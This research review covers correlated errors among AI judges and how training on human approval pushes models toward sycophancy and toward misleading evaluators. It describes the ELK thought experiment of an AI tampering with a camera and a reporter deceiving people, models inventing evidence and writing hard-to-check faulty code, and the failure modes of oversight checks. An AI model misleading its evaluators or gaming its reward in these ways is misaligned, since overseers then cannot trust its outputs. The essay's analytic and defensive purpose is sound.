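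*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking a claim against an article. On the main set of 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, was slightly less accurate than majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%).

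Newer models haven't removed the overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
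| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Pairs that combined a leading model with a small one had an error correlation of only 0.07, so mixing them gave the panel more independent information. The mixed panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three best judges, because the small models were wrong so often. On a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

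Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and the key is wrong on 3%. More than a third of the model's recorded errors would be correct answers marked wrong, and other good models would share them. This problem grows as models improve. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among their small models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference. The same check on the three leading models would be more informative.

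*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the errors shared by 15 small models. The models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

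*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Two models could both choose Philadelphia without having anything else in common, so Kim and colleagues' comparison with random choice may exaggerate how alike the models are. Voting is still no safer, because a tempting wrong answer can win however the models came to choose it.

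The highest accuracy a vote can reach depends on how often all the judges are wrong at once, which correlations between pairs of judges can't determine. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). No method that chooses among their answers could score more than 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted a shared failure rate of only about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also counted a problem as failed by every model even if their wrong answers differed, so a consistency test might have flagged some of the 17.

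A vote can also fail even when one of the judges knows the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Judges that approve too much

Machine judges can also share a tendency to accept what they are shown. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and had every model judge all of it. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

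Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy hides the bias. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right 90.7% of the time, while one that accepts everything without reading it is right 92.5% of the time.

The judges also missed many of the same faults. All 14 accepted the same 26% of the invalid feedback, even after the team had repaired some missing verdicts. If each judge had independently accepted 80% of the invalid feedback, all 14 would have accepted only about 4% of it.

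Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge's estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models. Majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the repairs. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object, reduced it to 2.8.

The minority veto estimates the overall share of invalid feedback well but misses most of the invalid items. It rejected only 30.9% of them and wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid ones. Among 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would let about 52 invalid pieces reach students and reject about 42 valid ones. The overall estimate is still close because these errors nearly cancel.

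The team's other remedy was a regression that jointly estimates each judge's error rates and each model's true share of valid feedback, anchored by human labels. Without human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With human labels for five models, the regression's prediction for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average. However, five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, so guessing the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. A test on models that differ more would better show how much the regression adds.

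Finding individual mistakes that every judge accepts requires new evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that tries to identify which of a panel's approvals are risky, then checks those claims against sources instead of adding more judges.

### Would people and models catch each other's mistakes?

People and models could usefully check each other if the two groups were wrong about different items, even if members of each group make the same mistakes. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up common misconceptions. But a tired annotator may overlook the word "will", and a model may make a mistake that no careful reader would.

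In the audit experiment by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, the experts working alone and the first AI agent were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden claims. This is somewhat encouraging, because independent mistakes would have produced about 15. But most of those claims contained planted errors that neither had any earlier reason to believe, and a popular misconception is more likely to mislead both.

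Kohli's results are harder to interpret. He estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for his nine models. But he defined the right answer as the majority choice of 100 annotators, so a misconception that most of them shared couldn't count as a human error. He also simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random for each item, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of the 1,000 items, so comparing people with models would at least have flagged those items, whichever group was wrong.

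Similar overall accuracy doesn't show that people and models make the same mistakes either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models did about as well as that of 925 people on 31 questions. The two crowds could have done badly on the same questions or on different ones. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's, so the overlap between their mistakes may change as models improve.

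A direct test for labelling could work like this:

1. Researchers draw items at random from ordinary work, and establish the correct answers by a means that relies on neither a vote nor a model's opinion, such as payroll records or biopsies.
2. Several people and several models answer every item separately, with the same information and without seeing each other's answers.
3. The researchers count the items that most of the people got wrong, those that most of the models got wrong, and those that both groups got wrong.

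Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, most people are wrong on 100 and most models are wrong on 100. If their mistakes are independent, both groups will be wrong on about ten of the same items, and people could catch around 90% of the models' mistakes. If both are wrong on 60 of the same items, people would miss 60% of the models' mistakes. The test would need many items, because all the models failed together on only 17 of Chen's 330 problems.

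Researchers can run this test only where they can establish the answers independently. To apply the result to a label such as "toxic", they would have to assume that people's and models' mistakes overlap as much there.

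## Does human judgement hold up when systems are trained to satisfy it?

A judge who misses one wrong answer in five can still be useful for measuring a model's accuracy, because a developer can estimate the miss rate and correct for it. But when the judge's approval becomes the reward in training, the model gets no reward for the four wrong answers the judge catches and full reward for the one the judge misses, so training makes answers like that one more common. The estimate of one in five then no longer applies, even though the judge is as careful as before.

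### How training widens the gap

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer *y* before training, and $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer, the probability after training is

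$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user is sure, but wrong, that the firm has already cut the 400 jobs. Before training, the model agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects the mistake 70% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, but one in ten is worded so well that it gets 3. The average reward is 1 for corrections and 0.3 for agreement, so the reward seems to favour the truth.

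| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 71% |

Gentle training reduces the false answers, but hard training more than doubles them because it increasingly favours the few that earn a reward of 3. A developer who checked at a strength of 0.5 would conclude that the reward was working. The damage is smaller if the model rarely gives the false answer to begin with. A model that gave it 1% of the time before training would give it about 5% of the time at a strength of 2.

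Selection has the same effect without any training. If 5% of a model's answers are false but more appealing than the rest, a developer who generates 20 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will keep a false one 64% of the time.

### A report of the facts or of what people would believe

A developer might try to get round the judge's blind spots by asking the model for information the judge lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to show why this is hard. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. It predicts what the camera will show under each possible plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let it be stolen and tamper with the camera so that the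 video looks just as good.

To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The developer therefore trains an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training cases are simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Two quite different reporters would do well on them:

- **The direct translator** converts the model's own information about the vault into terms that people use, and answers from that.
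- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so they get the same score. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developer needs the reporter.

With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator would fit the training data equally well. But if people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong, the translator mismatches those ten labels while the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

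Researchers have suggested ways to make training favour an honest reporter over a simulator. One is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that a simulator ignores much of the information in the model. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses that information as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video, so its answers vary without being any more honest.

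The thought experiment shows that a reporter could score perfectly on checkable cases and still deceive people elsewhere, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a reporter. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is the most natural way for a model to answer, and say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They want a method that works even in the worst case. Quality-control items help only to the extent that their author knows more than the annotators. For example, a developer who secretly swapped the diamond for a fake could catch a reporter that imitates the annotators, but not one that imitates the developer.

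### People's error rates before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on real evaluators. It used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Neither group knew whether an answer or program came from before or after training.

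The team ran the story task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the team used a simple automatic reward that resembled how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
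| Stories, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators weren't lazy, since those judging stories used their full three minutes and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote.

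This undermines the formula for correcting a judge's pass rate. Suppose people approve 90% of working programs and 30% of faulty ones, and 40% of a model's programs work. People then approve 54% of the model's programs, and the formula recovers the true 40%. If training raises the approval of faulty programs to 48% and changes nothing else, people approve 65%. A developer who still uses the old error rates would calculate that 58% of the programs work.

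In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the story task. It cut the stories so short in training that about 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

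They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so the original error rates remain the only ones measured on people. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their result changes what the original experiment shows, which is that Wen and colleagues' model became persuasive when it had no way to become accurate and its reward could not measure accuracy. When the evidence was available to the model and used in computing its reward, being right was the easier way to earn that reward. The original setup still resembles some real labelling, such as grading a summary without reading the article.

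Wen and colleagues' own data also support this. When they used the correct answers as the reward, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators much less. For the stories, even those correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit, so the experiment compares hurried judgement with careful judgement. Models also learn to exploit automated scorers, including flawed program tests, so replacing human evaluators doesn't by itself remove the problem.

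*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that approval rose while honesty fell. RLHF raised the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it increased weasel words by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. Unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements each rose by about 4%.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is the most studied case of human approval diverging from truth. The usual explanation is that people like to be agreed with. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found human evaluators more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

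Recent work has complicated this explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training, giving nine comparisons. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce the answers people prefer. After the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Falls in other comparisons nearly offset these rises, so the average increase across all nine was about a quarter of a point.

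The largest later rise in sycophancy followed a further stage of training with verifiable rewards. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, the model OLMo 3 rose from 82% after preference training to 94% in its final version. Using a reward that doesn't depend on people's opinions evidently doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

Studies of sycophancy disagree partly because they count different behaviours as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families and separated how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. If a model favours its own answer over the user's by a log-odds of 1 (about 2.7 to 1), a claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the user's answer will change the model's answer. If later training raises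 the model's initial lead to 3 (about 20 to 1), the same shift leaves its answer unchanged, so the model looks less sycophantic even though the claim moved it just as far.

By this measure, claims in the question influenced every model even before it was trained as an assistant, and claims from a professor had more influence than claims from an unreliable source. But before that training, the models mostly kept their answers when the user said only that they seemed wrong, while every version trained as an assistant dropped its answers more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models dropped confident answers about as often as doubtful ones, so they were not weighing the objection against their confidence in the answer.

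Preference training can also either increase or reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold between two versions of Meta's Llama 70B model that differed only in their later training. In another pair of models, preference training multiplied it by 3.6. Both results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which the direction depends on which answers earn higher rewards. The stage-by-stage studies don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy, because if the people who wrote or selected the example answers liked agreeable ones, the model learned that preference at the imitation stage.

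### Persuasion and the number of claims

An evaluator also has to resist a model that argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved opinion further than every group of humans, beating ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers with experience of the same charity.

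The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The people being persuaded could barely tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

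These people were giving opinions on policy, so a change of mind wasn't an error, and nobody paid them to check the claims. An annotator with the sources open should do better. The developers also hadn't trained the models on the participants' approval, so the experiments show what a persuasive model can do to a casual judge rather than what RLHF produces. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading doesn't protect labelling, because the developer records the verdict straight after the annotator has read the argument.

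### When the model's verdict comes first

A model can influence a label without presenting an argument. To save time, developers often show annotators a machine judge's verdict and ask them to correct it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers who labelled ambiguous material with a model's suggestions. That study didn't test experts, who may be more willing to overrule a model.

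Suppose an AI judge labels 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. Annotators who see its verdicts accept all the correct ones and fix 30 of the errors. The judge now matches 970 of the 1,000 human-approved labels, so it seems 97% accurate when it is 90% accurate. If the next judge is trained on these labels, it learns the other 70 errors as correct answers.

Showing annotators a model's labels saves time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 pieces of text. In a later trial, they worked without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. The comparison is too small, with only two annotators, to rule out anchoring, and it measured agreement rather than accuracy.

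There is also good evidence that models can improve human judgement. The experts who audited AI agents' arguments about research reports became much more accurate than they had been alone. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, a model caught items that annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. In both cases, people recorded their own answers before seeing the model's. The auditors also received evidence they could examine, whereas a bare verdict gives an annotator nothing to check. A model can therefore help people as well as anchor them, and when and how they get help probably matters more than whether they get any.

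### Remedies and their evidence

The simplest remedy is to have people judge first and see the model's answer afterwards. The model then can't influence their first judgement, and comparing the two answers shows where a second look is needed. The evidence for this order is mostly indirect, since *WhoSaidIt* adopted it as a precaution and didn't compare it with the reverse. Judging first also takes longer. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans* adds that people grading long answers alone often disagree, miss information and change their criteria. It proposes that experts decide which pieces of information an answer should contain. A model then finds them in the text, much as a machine judge applies a physician's rubric, but doesn't propose a verdict.

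Hidden test items can catch annotators who approve everything, but the items have to resemble the current model's answers. Wen and colleagues screened their story evaluators on ten practice arguments and dropped people who agreed blindly, keeping 35 of 45. Depending on the reward used in training, 71% or 76% of the evaluators still made more errors on the trained model's answers than on the original model's. Passing a test built from an earlier model's mistakes doesn't show that an annotator will spot those of the current model. Developers therefore need new items after each round of training, with answers established by slower or better-informed checking.

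Other remedies change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training. The penalty is not designed to lower that earlier level, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was already present at that stage. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback after people have seen the consequences of an answer. In its human study, shoppers rated an assistant when they decided whether to buy, and again after learning more about the product. Models trained on immediate feedback scored marginally higher on the immediate rating, which they had been trained to raise. As with the ulcer drugs, the important test is whether people are still satisfied later, and for many labels nobody learns whether they are.

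Evaluators could avoid relying on a model's answers by reading its internal activity. One detector that does this scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at recognising faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. A similar detector did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' model, which nobody had trained to mislead.

Withheld checks have the clearest record. The developer keeps some trustworthy answers out of training and uses them only to see whether accuracy rises along with approval. Wen and colleagues used this method to discover that their evaluators were approving more answers from models that had barely improved. It works only for questions where someone can establish the answer, so it wouldn't expose a human simulator in the cases that fool everyone. The checks also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer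 who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the withheld items is selecting for any flaw that raises the score, just as choosing the most appealing of 20 answers selects for any flaw that makes an answer more appealing.
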